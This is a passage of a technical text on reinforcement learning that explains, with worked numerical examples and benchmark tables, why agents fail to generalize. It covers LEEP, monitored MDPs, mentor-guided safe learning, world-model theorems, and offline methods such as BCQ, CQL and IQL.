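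Suppose staying put always gives a reward of 0, while pulling a lever gives 1 in 99 worlds out of 100 and −200 in the other. Always pulling is the best policy in 99% of the worlds, but its average reward across all of them is 0.99 − 2 = −1.01 per step. An agent that tosses a coin at each step to decide whether to pull loses half as much on average.

Now suppose there are two levers and two equally likely worlds. Pulling lever 1 earns 1 point in the first world and loses 2 in the second, and lever 2 does the reverse. An agent that has no memory and doesn't know which world it is in does best to stay put, even though an agent that knew would always pull a lever. An agent with memory can pull lever 1 once and then stick with whichever lever earns points. The first pull loses half a point on average, and every later pull earns 1.

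### Twenty wrong guesses in a row

Agents trained in the usual way often fail to use what they find out during a test episode. Ghosh and colleagues show this with a task close to ordinary image classification. The agent sees a picture and guesses which of ten labels is correct until it is right or has made 20 guesses. It loses one point for each wrong guess and none for a correct one.

Suppose the agent's first guess is right for 80% of new pictures. Q-learning chooses an action based on the state, which here is the picture. A wrong guess doesn't change the picture, so the Q-values stay the same and the agent guesses the same label again. On the 20% of pictures it gets wrong, it makes the same mistake 20 times, so its average return is 0.2 × −20 = −4.

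A second agent makes the same first guess, but crosses out each label that fails and picks at random among the rest. After one wrong guess, nine labels remain. On average it tries four more wrong labels before the right one, for a total of five mistakes. Its average return is therefore 0.2 × −5 = −1. An agent that guesses at random among all ten labels after its first mistake averages about −1.8. The best strategy is to try the labels in order of likelihood.

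All these agents score the same in training because, once they have learned the training pictures, they label each one correctly on the first attempt. The reward therefore doesn't favor ruling out a label that proved wrong over repeating it. The agents made wrong guesses early in training, but from those they learned only the right label for each picture, which doesn't help with a new one. They never had to learn how to recover from an error because they could eliminate errors by learning the labels. The same reasoning is an argument for training language-model agents over repeated attempts at one task, with their earlier failures visible to them.

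If the agent has no memory, some randomness helps. Ghosh and colleagues show that when guesses are unlimited, the best memoryless policy chooses each label with a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right. In the example, the favorite has an 80% chance and each other label about 2.2%, so the agent should guess the favorite only 40% of the time and each other label about 7% of the time. It averages four wrong guesses per picture, whereas an agent that always guesses its favorite never finishes a fifth of its episodes.

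Ghosh and colleagues ran the task with 10,000 training pictures from FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. They trained a neural network with Q-learning. In training, it did as well as two modified agents, one that switched to random guesses after a first mistake and one that worked by elimination. On new pictures, it did worse than both. Missing actions cannot explain this gap, because Ghosh and colleagues had given the network the result of every possible guess for every training picture before training began.

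### Randomness only where the agent is unsure

Engineers often add a bonus for randomness to the reward in training, partly to keep the agent exploring. This would stop an agent from repeating one guess forever, but Ghosh and colleagues prove that adding randomness uniformly can fail badly. Their example is a road that forks 20 times, with the goal equally likely to be at the far left end or the far right end. An agent that reaches a wrong end goes back to the start.

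The best memoryless policy picks a side at random at the first fork and then keeps turning the same way, so half its attempts succeed. If the agent takes a random wrong turn 10% of the time at each of the other 19 forks, its success rate per attempt falls to 0.5 × 0.9¹⁹, or about 7%. With no randomness, the agent goes to the same end every time and never succeeds if the goal is at the other end. The agent should therefore act randomly only at the first fork, where it doesn't know which side the goal is on.

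Their method, LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP), is meant to produce this pattern in large games. It trains four policies, each on a different random selection of the training levels. It combines them by taking the highest probability any of them gives each action, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. With just two policies, for example, if one gives left and right 90% and 10% and the other gives 20% and 80%, the combination is about 53% and 47%. If both give 90% and 10%, the combination does too. A penalty during training discourages each policy from differing much from the combination, so the policies differ mainly where their selections of levels taught them different things.

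Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on four games from Procgen, a benchmark that uses a program to generate game levels. They chose games in which earlier researchers had found large gaps between training and test scores. The agents trained on 200 levels and were then tested on the full range. Ghosh and colleagues compared LEEP with PPO, the policy-gradient method described earlier, including a bonus for randomness. *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (Rahme, 2022) reports the scores, along with those of a PPO agent with memory.

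| Test return after 25 million steps | Maze | Heist | BigFish | Dodgeball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.11 | 2.84 | 3.89 | 1.68 |
| PPO with memory | 5.25 | 2.83 | 2.74 | 1.57 |
| LEEP | 6.53 | 3.73 | 4.16 | 1.69 |

LEEP improves on PPO by 28% in Maze and 31% in Heist. In BigFish, the difference is small compared with the variation between PPO runs. Ghosh and colleagues (2021) also count Dodgeball as a clear win, but Rahme's figures show a tie, perhaps because they come from a different point in training. When Ghosh and colleagues cut the Maze training set to 50 levels, PPO's test score, unlike LEEP's, fell during training and ended below that of the untrained random policy.

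The agent with memory is the most informative comparison. It included a network that identified the training level from the episode so far with over 99% accuracy, yet the agent generalized no better than plain PPO. According to Rahme, identifying the levels added nothing because they were already fully visible in training. This fits the guessing task, where memory helps only if training gives the agent a reason to use it.

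Some of LEEP's gain comes from having several policies. In Maze, a mixture of policies trained without the penalty beat PPO, though it did not match LEEP. Going from one policy to two, four and eight raised LEEP's Maze score from 5.11 to 5.85, 6.53 and 6.91. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that a few policies only crudely represent all the environments that fit the data. LEEP also has no memory, so it can vary its guesses but can't rule out the ones that failed.

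### Treating new situations as old ones

A newer proof is more hopeful about unfamiliar situations. Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, first bound the damage for an agent that cannot generalize at all. If it acts perfectly after every history it has seen, where a history is everything it has observed and done in the episode, and arbitrarily after all others, then

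loss ≤ (share of time in unseen histories) × (highest possible return) / (1 − γ)

If the agent spends 1% of its time in unseen histories, the bound is 10% of the highest possible return when γ is 0.9. Raising γ to 0.99 makes the bound equal to the highest possible return, so it no longer guarantees anything.

No agent can see every history, since there are infinitely many, but it may not have to tell them all apart. Mustakim and Lehnert use the children's game in which a player hears "warm" when moving toward a hidden object and "cold" when moving away. Their agent moves on an infinite grid and practises within three steps of the goal. It never learns its position, but it can find the goal in close to the shortest time by sorting its recent moves and answers into just eight directions of travel. Those categories work equally well a thousand steps away, where the agent never trained.

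Their main theorem bounds the loss on such larger tasks, and the bound improves with fewer categories, as long as they still separate situations that need different actions. The proof assumes that the agent already has a suitable set of categories, which the zookeeper lacks because it hasn't learned which features of a map matter.

### Rewards the agent cannot see

In the guessing task, the agent receives a penalty for each mistake, even if it ignores the penalty. In other tasks, the agent often receives no such signal. For example, a delivery robot might learn whether a parcel was intact only if it waits a minute while the customer opens it. Damage counts against the robot whether or not it waits, but most of the time the robot doesn't find out.

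Parisi and colleagues introduced the monitored Markov decision process in 2024 for problems like this. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) describes an agent that deals with two systems at once. The environment still produces a reward at each step. A monitor, with its own states and actions, determines whether the agent sees that reward or a blank. Using the monitor can carry a penalty, such as the minute the robot spends at the door.

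A blank is different from a reward of zero. If the robot records every unseen outcome as 0 and every parcel it sees damaged as −20, it will learn to prefer customers who don't open parcels in front of it. This error resembles the zero in an empty table entry that made untried actions look better than a delivery.

Agents usually handle ignorance during training through optimism. They assume that anything they haven't tried is excellent, then correct the estimate by trying it. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) shows how this fails when rewards are hidden. An agent on a grid can collect a small coin nearby or a large coin farther away, but it sees a coin's value only after pressing a button. Every other tile has a visible penalty that grows with distance from the large coin. An optimistic agent gives both coins the same high value and takes the small one because that ends the penalties sooner. It doesn't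 see the coin's value, so it doesn't revise its estimate and does the same in the next episode.

To learn the best policy, the agent first has to press the button, which earns no reward by itself and seems to waste steps. The visible penalties don't help, even though they point toward the large coin.

In other problems, an agent can see hidden rewards without pressing a button. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the examples of carrying a special item and working in areas that have sensors. An agent that learns how its monitor works can plan trips to places where it will see rewards. It can also model the rewards it has seen and use the model to predict the missing ones, a method Parisi and colleagues proposed for problems small enough to represent in a table.

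Some rewards stay hidden whatever the agent does, so it cannot distinguish between two worlds that differ only in those rewards. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* calls the extreme case, where the agent never sees any reward, hopeless. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* sets a lower target for such problems, called minimax-optimality, which is the best result the agent can guarantee in the worst case. This resembles the pessimism used with incomplete logs, except that here the agent can still explore.

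### Mistakes that cannot be undone

The coin-collecting agent can recover from a wrong action because a new episode begins soon afterwards. If a real robot drives into the canal, no later delivery makes up for it. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, reduce this difficulty to a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can find out which is which only by choosing, and it cannot switch afterwards.

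Guarantees for trial-and-error learning usually concern regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with some reference policy. A learner succeeds if its average regret per step shrinks toward zero, so it can make many mistakes as long as it recovers from them. To ensure that recovery is possible, researchers have assumed that the environment resets periodically or that the agent can reach any state from any other. Some instead compare the agent with the best it could do from its current state. By that standard, an agent counts as performing perfectly once it is trapped where all actions are equally bad.

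*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) drops the assumption that the agent can recover from its mistakes and gives it a mentor. At each step the agent either acts or asks, and if it asks, the mentor shows what they would do. The agent is scored on its probability of avoiding catastrophe at every step, which is the product of the probabilities for each step. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has a 37% chance of surviving a thousand steps. So the total risk over all the steps has to go to zero, not just the average risk per step.

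The agent also needs a way to apply the mentor's answers to situations it hasn't asked about. The assumption, called local generalization, is that using the mentor's action from a similar situation adds little risk:

| safety of the mentor's action here − safety of the mentor's action from there | ≤ L × distance between the two situations

The constant L sets how quickly old advice becomes unreliable.

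Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that even with a perfectly safe mentor, if the agent asks for help in a share of steps that shrinks toward zero, then in the worst case its chance of causing a catastrophe approaches certainty. The proof divides a line of possible situations into sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and the agent learns nothing about the next section from advice about the current one.

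With L at 1, a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, the agent asks no questions in at least 9,000 sections. It has to guess there and is wrong about half the time, so it takes about 450,000 risky steps. The risk averages 1 in 40,000 per risky step, so the agent's chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor would certainly survive.

The positive result also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes. The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. Before taking an action that a candidate policy recommends, it finds the most similar situation in which the mentor chose the same action, and if that situation is too different from the current one, it asks the mentor. The learning rule limits the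 number of mistakes, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each one is. With a suitable similarity threshold, the gap in survival between agent and mentor goes to zero as the number of steps grows, and so does the share of steps on which the agent asks for help.

The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn high reward in a world with irreversible actions and no resets. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues proved that it can. The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while its questions become rare. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers and never sees a reward. Its behavior can't depend on what counts as a catastrophe, so the safety guarantee holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies the proof's assumptions. The proof uses definitions that measure how far the agent drifts from the states the mentor would have reached. An agent that stays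 close to those states, and usually acts as the mentor would, earns nearly the same reward.

The agent's questions are guaranteed to be rare only over very long runs. If T is the number of steps and n the number of features that describe a situation, the 2024 bound on questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, that allows 100,000 questions in a million steps with one feature, and about 720,000 with ten. With ten features, the run must be about four trillion times as long to halve the share of steps on which the bound allows questions. The 2025 algorithm lowers the ten-feature limit for a million steps to about 530,000. These are upper limits, and a real agent might ask far fewer questions, but the proofs don't guarantee that.

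The proofs also guarantee, at best, that the agent will do as well as its mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor may end up careless. The agent also needs a sound measure of how similar two situations are. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry about the same risk, but if the danger rises sharply at 3 mm, a measure based on size alone will wrongly treat them as alike. If the delivery robot can't detect ice, a mentor who avoids the canal path after seeing ice will seem inconsistent, and the proofs don't cover that case.

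### Competence and a model of the world

The agents in these proofs fail because they don't know enough about how the world responds to their actions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a kind of converse in *General agents contain world models*. They show that an agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of long tasks must have learned a world model, which they define as an estimate of the probability of each next state after each action, with a limit on the error.

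Their agent receives a goal along with its observations. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the bridge, then taking the lift, then ringing the bell, or a choice between sequences. The number of subgoals in the longest sequence is the depth, n. The agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The theorem then states that anyone who can observe the agent's choices can work out each transition probability P with

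error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof recovers the probabilities from the agent's choices between pairs of goals. Suppose the lift beside the footbridge works nine times in ten. Given a choice between a goal that requires at least nine successes in ten tries and one that requires at most eight, a competent robot picks the first, which has a 74% chance. If the choice is between ten successes and at most nine, it picks the second, because ten in a row has only a 35% chance. The point where its preference switches shows roughly how reliable the lift is, and longer sequences give a more precise estimate. For an agent with a failure rate of 10%, the bound on the error for the lift is 14 percentage points at depth 11 and 4.5 at depth 101.

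An agent that plans only one step ahead doesn't need a model of its environment. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent always chooses perfectly, its choices can't be used to infer anything useful about the probabilities of different outcomes. The agent only has to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely that action is to work.

The result is weak for rare events. For an event that happens once in a thousand tries, the error at depth 101 can be almost five in a thousand, so an agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the definition of competence. Yet some rare events, such as the lift door closing on the robot, are the ones an engineer would most want the model to get right.

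The proof assumes a finite world whose rules never change and that the agent sees in full. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to extend the result beyond some of these conditions. Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out the irreversible mistakes considered in the mentor proofs.

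One can also object to the word "contain", because the theorem shows that an outsider could reconstruct a model from the agent's choices, but not that the agent consults one when it acts. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term is still ambiguous and that even a plain policy can count as implicitly containing a model. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they mean information encoded in the policy, so the objection doesn't refute their claim, but the claim is weaker than their title suggests. An accurate model also doesn't determine what the agent will use it for, so the agent may still competently pursue an unintended goal, which is called goal misgeneralization.

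A more serious limit is that the theorem assumes the agent is competent in the new place. It gives no reason to expect that competence in the training towns will carry over. If anything, it suggests that incomplete training data can prevent competence. For the two towns with identical logs but different canal paths, the agent has one policy, which encodes one set of probabilities. Those probabilities are wrong in at least one of the towns, so the agent cannot be competent there at the long tasks the theorem describes.

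## Experiments with agents trained only on stored data

The lower bounds for learning from logs describe worst cases, so ordinary tasks might be far easier. Fujimoto and colleagues tested a standard algorithm on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward by hopping forward without falling over. Each agent learned from up to a million recorded steps and could not collect more.

The algorithm was Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), a relative of Q-learning for actions that are continuous quantities, such as how hard to turn a joint. No program can compare the Q-values of infinitely many joint forces, so DDPG uses two networks. A critic estimates Q-values, and an actor outputs one action for each state. Training moves the critic's estimate toward

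r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

and adjusts the actor π to output the action that the critic rates highest. As in Q-learning, the record may contain nothing like the next action, π(s′).

### The Hopper experiment

The most varied dataset came from a DDPG agent that trained for a million steps, with strong random noise added to its actions to give wide coverage. A new agent that learned from the complete record still performed significantly worse than the one that had gathered the data, and its value estimates were highly unstable.

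In a closer comparison, two DDPG agents trained side by side for a million steps. Only one chose actions, but both learned from the resulting data with the same algorithm, so they otherwise differed only in their random starting weights. The passive agent did much worse in every trial. Its value estimates diverged, while the acting agent's stayed stable.

For the remaining dataset, Fujimoto and colleagues trained 15 agents, kept the best five as experts and recorded each one hopping for a million steps. An agent trained on an expert's record soon stopped acting like the expert. Its value estimates rapidly rose above its actual returns, and it failed to learn the task.

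This last failure is the most informative, because a program that simply copied the expert did better than every other method on the same data. An expert's log contains almost nothing but good actions. For a given posture, it includes the result of pushing the leg with about the right force but not of pushing twice as hard, so the critic's estimate for the harder push is a guess. The actor shifts toward any action whose estimate is too high, and the critic then uses that inflated value as a target for the previous step. Because an expert rarely falls, the log has few falls from which the critic could learn that its guess was wrong.

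The same mistake can help an agent that can act, because trying an overrated action either corrects the estimate or reveals a better choice. In the shared-data experiment, the acting agent kept trying the actions it overrated. The passive agent started from different weights and overrated different actions, which the acting agent was not especially likely to try.

### Restricting the agent to recorded actions

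Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy, Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), adapts their rule of considering only recorded actions to neural networks. It trains a generative model to produce actions like those in the data for a given state. At each decision, BCQ draws ten candidate actions from this model, uses another network to adjust each one by at most a small amount Φ, and takes the candidate with the highest Q-value. BCQ imitates the behavior in the data if it draws one candidate and makes no adjustment, and becomes ordinary Q-learning if the number of candidates and the adjustment are unlimited.

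BCQ also keeps two Q-networks and computes its target from both:

r + γ max [ 0.75 × lower estimate + 0.25 × higher estimate ]

The target uses the maximum value over the candidate actions. If the two networks estimate 6 and 10 for a candidate, its value in the target is 7, whereas two estimates of 8 give 8. The networks tend to disagree where data is sparse, so this rule favors actions that lead to states that the data covers well.

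BCQ matched or outperformed the agent that gathered the data in every Hopper test, with the same settings throughout. Fujimoto and colleagues also gave it 100,000 steps from experts that acted randomly 30% of the time and had noise added to their other actions. Copying and standard deep reinforcement learning both did poorly on this data. BCQ clearly outperformed the noisy demonstrator, though this is easier than outperforming the expert without the noise. On clean expert data, raising Φ lowered BCQ's returns and made its value estimates less stable, as expected if departures from the data caused the original failure.

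The problem also appeared in Atari video games, where the agent chooses among a few joystick moves. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019) collected 10 million steps from one partly trained agent. Most of the algorithms tested on this data did worse than the agent that had produced it. The version of BCQ for joystick moves excludes any action whose estimated probability in the data, relative to that of the most common action, falls below a threshold. It beat the other algorithms but mostly matched how the partly trained agent played without its random moves, and the researchers described this level of play as often unsatisfactory.

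Agarwal and colleagues had reached a more hopeful conclusion in 2019. In their experiments, standard algorithms trained on 50 million stored Atari steps performed nearly as well as an agent that could act in the games. Their dataset was five times as large as the other study's, and it contained an agent's whole training history, including its early mistakes and later corrections. Because the datasets differ in both size and variety, comparing the two studies can't show which mattered more.

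### Lowering the values of unseen actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) leaves every action available but makes untried ones look worse. For each record, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual squared error and minimize the sum:

α [ log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded action) ] + ½ [ Q(s, recorded action) − target ]²

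The sum Σ runs over all actions available in the state, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the couriers always take the main road at some junction. The network gives the main road a value of 10, the canal path 12 and a side street 8, though neither the path nor the side street appears in the data. The logarithm is 12.14, so the bracket after α is 2.14. Training shrinks the bracket by lowering the canal path's value with a weight of 0.87 and the side street's with a weight of 0.02, while raising the main road's value. Once the canal path's value has fallen to 5, the bracket is 0.13 and the penalty barely lowers that value further. The penalty therefore acts mainly on whichever unrecorded action the network currently overrates.

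Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, the estimated value of the agent's policy is very likely to be at or below its true value, though individual Q-values can still be too high. Their main theorem assumes, for simplicity, that every action appears in the data at least occasionally, so it applies more directly to rare actions than to absent ones.

The proof also shows how pessimistic CQL can become. If the policy always takes the same action in a state, and sampling error is negligible, each such decision lowers the estimate by

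α × (1 / the action's share of the records in that state − 1)

The penalty is 0.11α for an action that makes up 90% of the records, 9α for one that makes up 10%, and 99α for one that makes up 1%. It depends on the action's share of the records, not on how many there are. If couriers passed the junction a million times and took the canal path on 1% of those trips, the log has 10,000 records of the path, plenty for an accurate estimate, but the penalty is still 99α. By contrast, the penalty in Rashidinejad and colleagues' proof shrinks as records accumulate. Kumar and colleagues note that α can be smaller when there is more data, but the engineer has to choose it.

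Kumar and colleagues report that CQL achieved final returns two to five times those of earlier methods on many tasks, and on several datasets of human demonstrations it was the only method that did better than copying the demonstrations. But its performance depends on implementation details. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that CQL's general form minimizes and maximizes at the same time, which can make training unstable, and that the logarithm in its formula cannot be computed exactly for continuous actions. Programs approximate it by sampling actions. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that sampling 50 actions instead of 10, together with a lower learning rate and a different activation function, raised CQL's scores significantly.

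### Learning without looking up unseen actions

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids estimating values for unrecorded actions during training. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, replace the max with a state value V(s) that they learn only from recorded actions. V(s) is the number that minimizes the average of

weight × [ Q(s, recorded action) − V(s) ]²

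The weight is τ when the action's Q-value is above V(s) and 1 − τ when it is below. With τ at 0.5, V(s) is the ordinary average of the Q-values. A higher τ moves it toward the Q-value of the best recorded action. If three equally common actions have Q-values of 10, 6 and 2, V(s) is 6 with τ at 0.5, 7.2 at 0.7, 8.9 at 0.9 and 9.9 at 0.99.

IQL then moves Q(s, a) toward r + γ V(s′). Learning V separately keeps IQL from overvaluing actions that occasionally turn out well by chance. Suppose a shortcut usually ends at a broken lift but occasionally saves ten minutes. Q averages over those outcomes, and V then gives more weight to the actions with the best averages. If IQL applied the uneven weights directly to r + γ Q(s′, a′), the few lucky trips would inflate its estimate of the shortcut's value.

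IQL obtains a policy by copying the recorded actions, weighting each by exp(β [Q(s, a) − V(s)]). With β at 1, it copies the action worth 10 about 55 times as strongly as the one worth 6. With β at 0, it copies all the recorded actions equally. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* presents IQL as evidence that an agent can improve on its data without maximizing over actions that the data doesn't support.

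IQL can still undervalue a good action that is rare. Suppose 1% of the recorded actions in a state are worth 10 and the rest are worth 2. With τ at 0.9, V(s) is only 2.7, and even with τ at 0.99 it is 6. But raising τ further makes V(s) follow records whose Q-values are too high by chance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes 0.7 as a balance between using the best recorded actions and limiting this noise.

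### Scores on a shared benchmark

Researchers usually compare these methods on D4RL, a collection of fixed datasets mostly from simulated robots. They scale the scores so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100. The results below come from *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024). "Medium" data comes from a partly trained agent, and "replay" data comes from such an agent's training history. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze. The one-step method estimates the value of the recorded behavior and improves on it only once.

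| Dataset | Copying | One-step | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 56.2 | 87.5 | 53.0 | 66.2 |
| Hopper, medium replay | 21.8 | 98.5 | 88.7 | 94.7 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 42.0 | 50.4 | 47.0 | 47.4 |
| AntMaze, small maze | 66.8 | 54.0 | 82.6 | 89.6 |
| AntMaze, large maze, diverse data | 0.0 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 46.0 |

The one-step method scores highest on all three running and hopping datasets but almost never succeeds in the large maze. There, the agent must join parts of different recorded routes, which requires passing value estimates back through many decisions. An agent can therefore do well on the popular locomotion tasks with little long-term planning. CQL scores slightly below copying on medium Hopper data, so adding pessimism to Q-learning does not always improve on the behavior in the data.

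### When pessimism goes too far

CQL's penalty depends on each action's share of the data, so one would expect CQL to struggle when good actions make up a small share. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert and random records for two simulated bodies and found that CQL's performance fell as the random share rose. Part of that decline may simply come from having a smaller share of expert records.

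More recent methods try to set the penalty more precisely. Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Dynamic Uncertainty Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper, argue that existing methods are often so pessimistic that the agent settles for an inferior policy. Their method, DURL, trains several Q-networks and uses a target of

r + γ ( mean estimate − β × standard deviation of the estimates )

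Suppose an untried action is worth 5 and three networks estimate its value at 4, 6 and 8. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 1.63. The action's score is the mean minus β standard deviations. If β is 1, the score is 4.4, which beats a recorded action worth 4. If β is 3, the score falls to 1.1 and the agent rejects the action. DURL adjusts β during training. It also estimates how densely the data covers each sampled action and applies an extra penalty only where coverage is thin, to avoid wrongly lowering the values of well-recorded actions.

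DURL averages 84.5 over 15 D4RL datasets, against 66.7 for CQL. On medium Hopper data, it scores 92.4 against CQL's 52.5. These gains are consistent with the argument about pessimism, but DURL also adds several networks and a density model, so comparing it with CQL doesn't isolate the effect of changing the pessimism. On two of the three datasets of random behavior, DURL scores below MCQ, an older method with a deliberately mild penalty. The results are stronger evidence that CQL is too pessimistic than that adjusting the pessimism during training helps.

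### Returning to familiar states

BCQ, CQL and IQL deal with unfamiliar actions in recorded states, but an agent can also end up in a state that the data doesn't contain. Mao and colleagues list three ways this can happen: the agent takes an unfamiliar action, the environment produces an unusual outcome, or a disturbance such as wind pushes the agent off course. The policy wasn't trained on such states, so its next action is largely arbitrary and may take the agent still further from the data.

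Their method, SCAS, trains the agent to come back. Take a recorded move from state s to state s′. SCAS adds random noise to s, producing a nearby state ŝ, and uses a model learned from the data to predict where the policy's action would lead from there. It then adjusts the policy to reduce

exp( α [ V(s′) − V(s) ] ) × (distance between the predicted next state and s′)²

This teaches the delivery robot, when bumped a metre sideways, to steer toward the place the courier reached next. The exponential gives more weight to moves that led somewhere better. With α at 1, a move that raised the value by 2 counts 7.4 times as much as one that left it unchanged. The weighting matters because a familiar state can still be a bad one to return to.

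SCAS scores 102.5 on medium Hopper data, while two earlier correction methods without this weighting score 64.7 and 62.0. When Mao and colleagues removed the correction term, the value estimates on Hopper diverged, much as in the 2019 experiment. They also added random noise to the agent's actions for up to 40 steps per episode, and SCAS lost less performance than CQL. But the model that predicts the way back is trained on the same data, so its predictions become less reliable the further the agent strays from that data. SCAS limits this by predicting only one step ahead.

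*Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Jiang and Tan, 2026) presents DASP, a method that adds a bonus for actions whose predicted next states are common in the data, without requiring the agent to head for a particular recorded state. Large pushes lowered DASP's HalfCheetah score from 70.4 to 54.6, and that of RORL, an earlier method designed for robustness, from 66.8 to 35.4. On Hopper, an older correction method scored higher than DASP under large pushes, at 94.7 against 89.5.

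The DASP paper also tests excessive caution more cleanly than the comparison between DURL and CQL does, by changing only the weight on the bonus for familiar states. Raising that weight from 0.1 to 100 lowered the score from 70.4 to 51.6 on HalfCheetah and from 108.6 to 100.8 on Hopper, because the agent passed up better actions to stay near the data.

Jiang and colleagues also varied the size of the medium datasets from 200,000 to 800,000 steps and concluded that unfamiliar states become less of a problem with massive amounts of data. That seems plausible for a simulated body that repeats the same few movements, but it would not follow for a delivery company if all its additional logs came from the main road.

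### Live practice after offline training

An agent that can act after offline training can correct some of its remaining errors. Kostrikov and colleagues report that IQL performs strongly when it continues learning this way. IQL needs little change to do this, because the agent's new actions enter the data immediately, and V(s) can then reflect them.

However, live practice corrects overestimates of an action's value better than underestimates, because the agent soon tries actions it overrates but has no reason to try ones it underrates. A pessimistic agent may therefore keep avoiding a good route even after it can test it, unless the designers make it explore.

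Very low estimates can also make a bad action look good. Suppose the main road is really worth −10, but offline training has lowered its estimated value to −40. Early in live practice, the robot tries a detour and earns −25. It then prefers the detour, which is 15 points worse, until its estimate for the main road recovers. *Offline-to-online Reinforcement Learning for Image-based Grasping with Scarce Demonstrations* (2024), which builds on CQL to train a grasping agent, describes a modification that limits this problem. Calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL), which Nakamoto and colleagues introduced in 2023, penalizes an unseen action only while its estimated value exceeds what the recorded behavior achieved. In the example, the penalty would stop lowering an estimate once it reached about −10.

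### Simulated bodies and dense data

Most of these experiments use the same few simulated robots and test the agent in the simulator that produced its data, so there is no sim-to-real gap. The data also includes everything the policy will see when it acts, so no context is missing. In Hopper and similar tasks, the agent receives a reward at every step.

The data is also unusually dense. A million steps cover a one-legged robot's movements far better than a million courier trips would cover a town, and even the smallest dataset in the DASP experiments had 200,000 steps. Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that such tasks are small compared with real ones. This makes their negative result more persuasive, because the algorithm failed where learning should have been relatively easy. High scores on the same tasks are weaker evidence of how an algorithm would perform on harder ones.

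Choosing the settings is also difficult. Jiang and colleagues used simulator scores to choose a weight for each task, and settled on a different one for Walker2d, a two-legged body, than for Hopper and HalfCheetah. Mao and colleagues avoided this tuning by using the same settings for every dataset. An engineer with only the couriers' logs would have to send robots into town to compare weights by their live scores, and a robot trained with the wrong weight might fall into the canal.

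## Experiments on long chains of decisions

Unlike Hopper, many harder tasks require thousands of different decisions to fit together. If these tasks are hard only because data is scarce, an agent trained on enough recorded data should solve them. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* with up to a billion recorded steps per task, about a thousand times the usual amount.

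### A billion recorded steps

Park and colleagues used four simulated robot tasks. In one, an arm rearranges eight cubes. In two, it solves the puzzle Lights Out on a board of 20 or 24 buttons. In the fourth, a humanoid walks through a giant maze. Scripts produced the data by moving random cubes, pressing random buttons and walking to random places, without using the test goals. The agent's only reward signal was whether it had reached its goal.

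To study long tasks separately from missing data, the researchers gave the agents exact positions instead of camera images and removed test goals that might require behavior unlike that in the data. They describe only one removal in detail, from an easier task with two cubes. To check the data's coverage, they trained agents on smaller versions of the tasks, using data from the same scripts, and the standard methods generally did well on these versions.

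None of four standard methods solved all four full tasks. The methods were copying; IQL; contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL), which learns values without bootstrapping; and SAC+BC, an actor-critic method that penalizes departures from the recorded actions. All four methods scored zero on the eight cubes, even with a billion steps of data. On the 20-button puzzle, SAC+BC reached 17% of the goals with a million recorded steps and 16% with a billion. IQL and CRL finished at 19%, because both reached one of the five test goals almost every time and never reached the other four.

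Park and colleagues enlarged SAC+BC's networks up to 35-fold, to 591 million parameters, which took eight days to train. Scores improved on some tasks, but the agent still mastered none of the hardest ones. Training five times as long helped only in the maze.

The study separates the effects of a long horizon from those of missing data better on some tasks than on others. The billion-step datasets for the arm contain about ten million basic actions, such as pressing a button. That averages about ten presses for each of the roughly one million patterns of 20 lights, but less than one for each of the 17 million patterns of 24 lights. Covering the arrangements of cubes is far harder. If each cube could be in 100 places, two cubes would have 10,000 arrangements and eight would have 10¹⁶, so success with two cubes doesn't establish that the eight-cube data covers enough. The 20-button puzzle separates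 the two effects best, because another method later reached 98% of the goals from the same data.

### The combination lock

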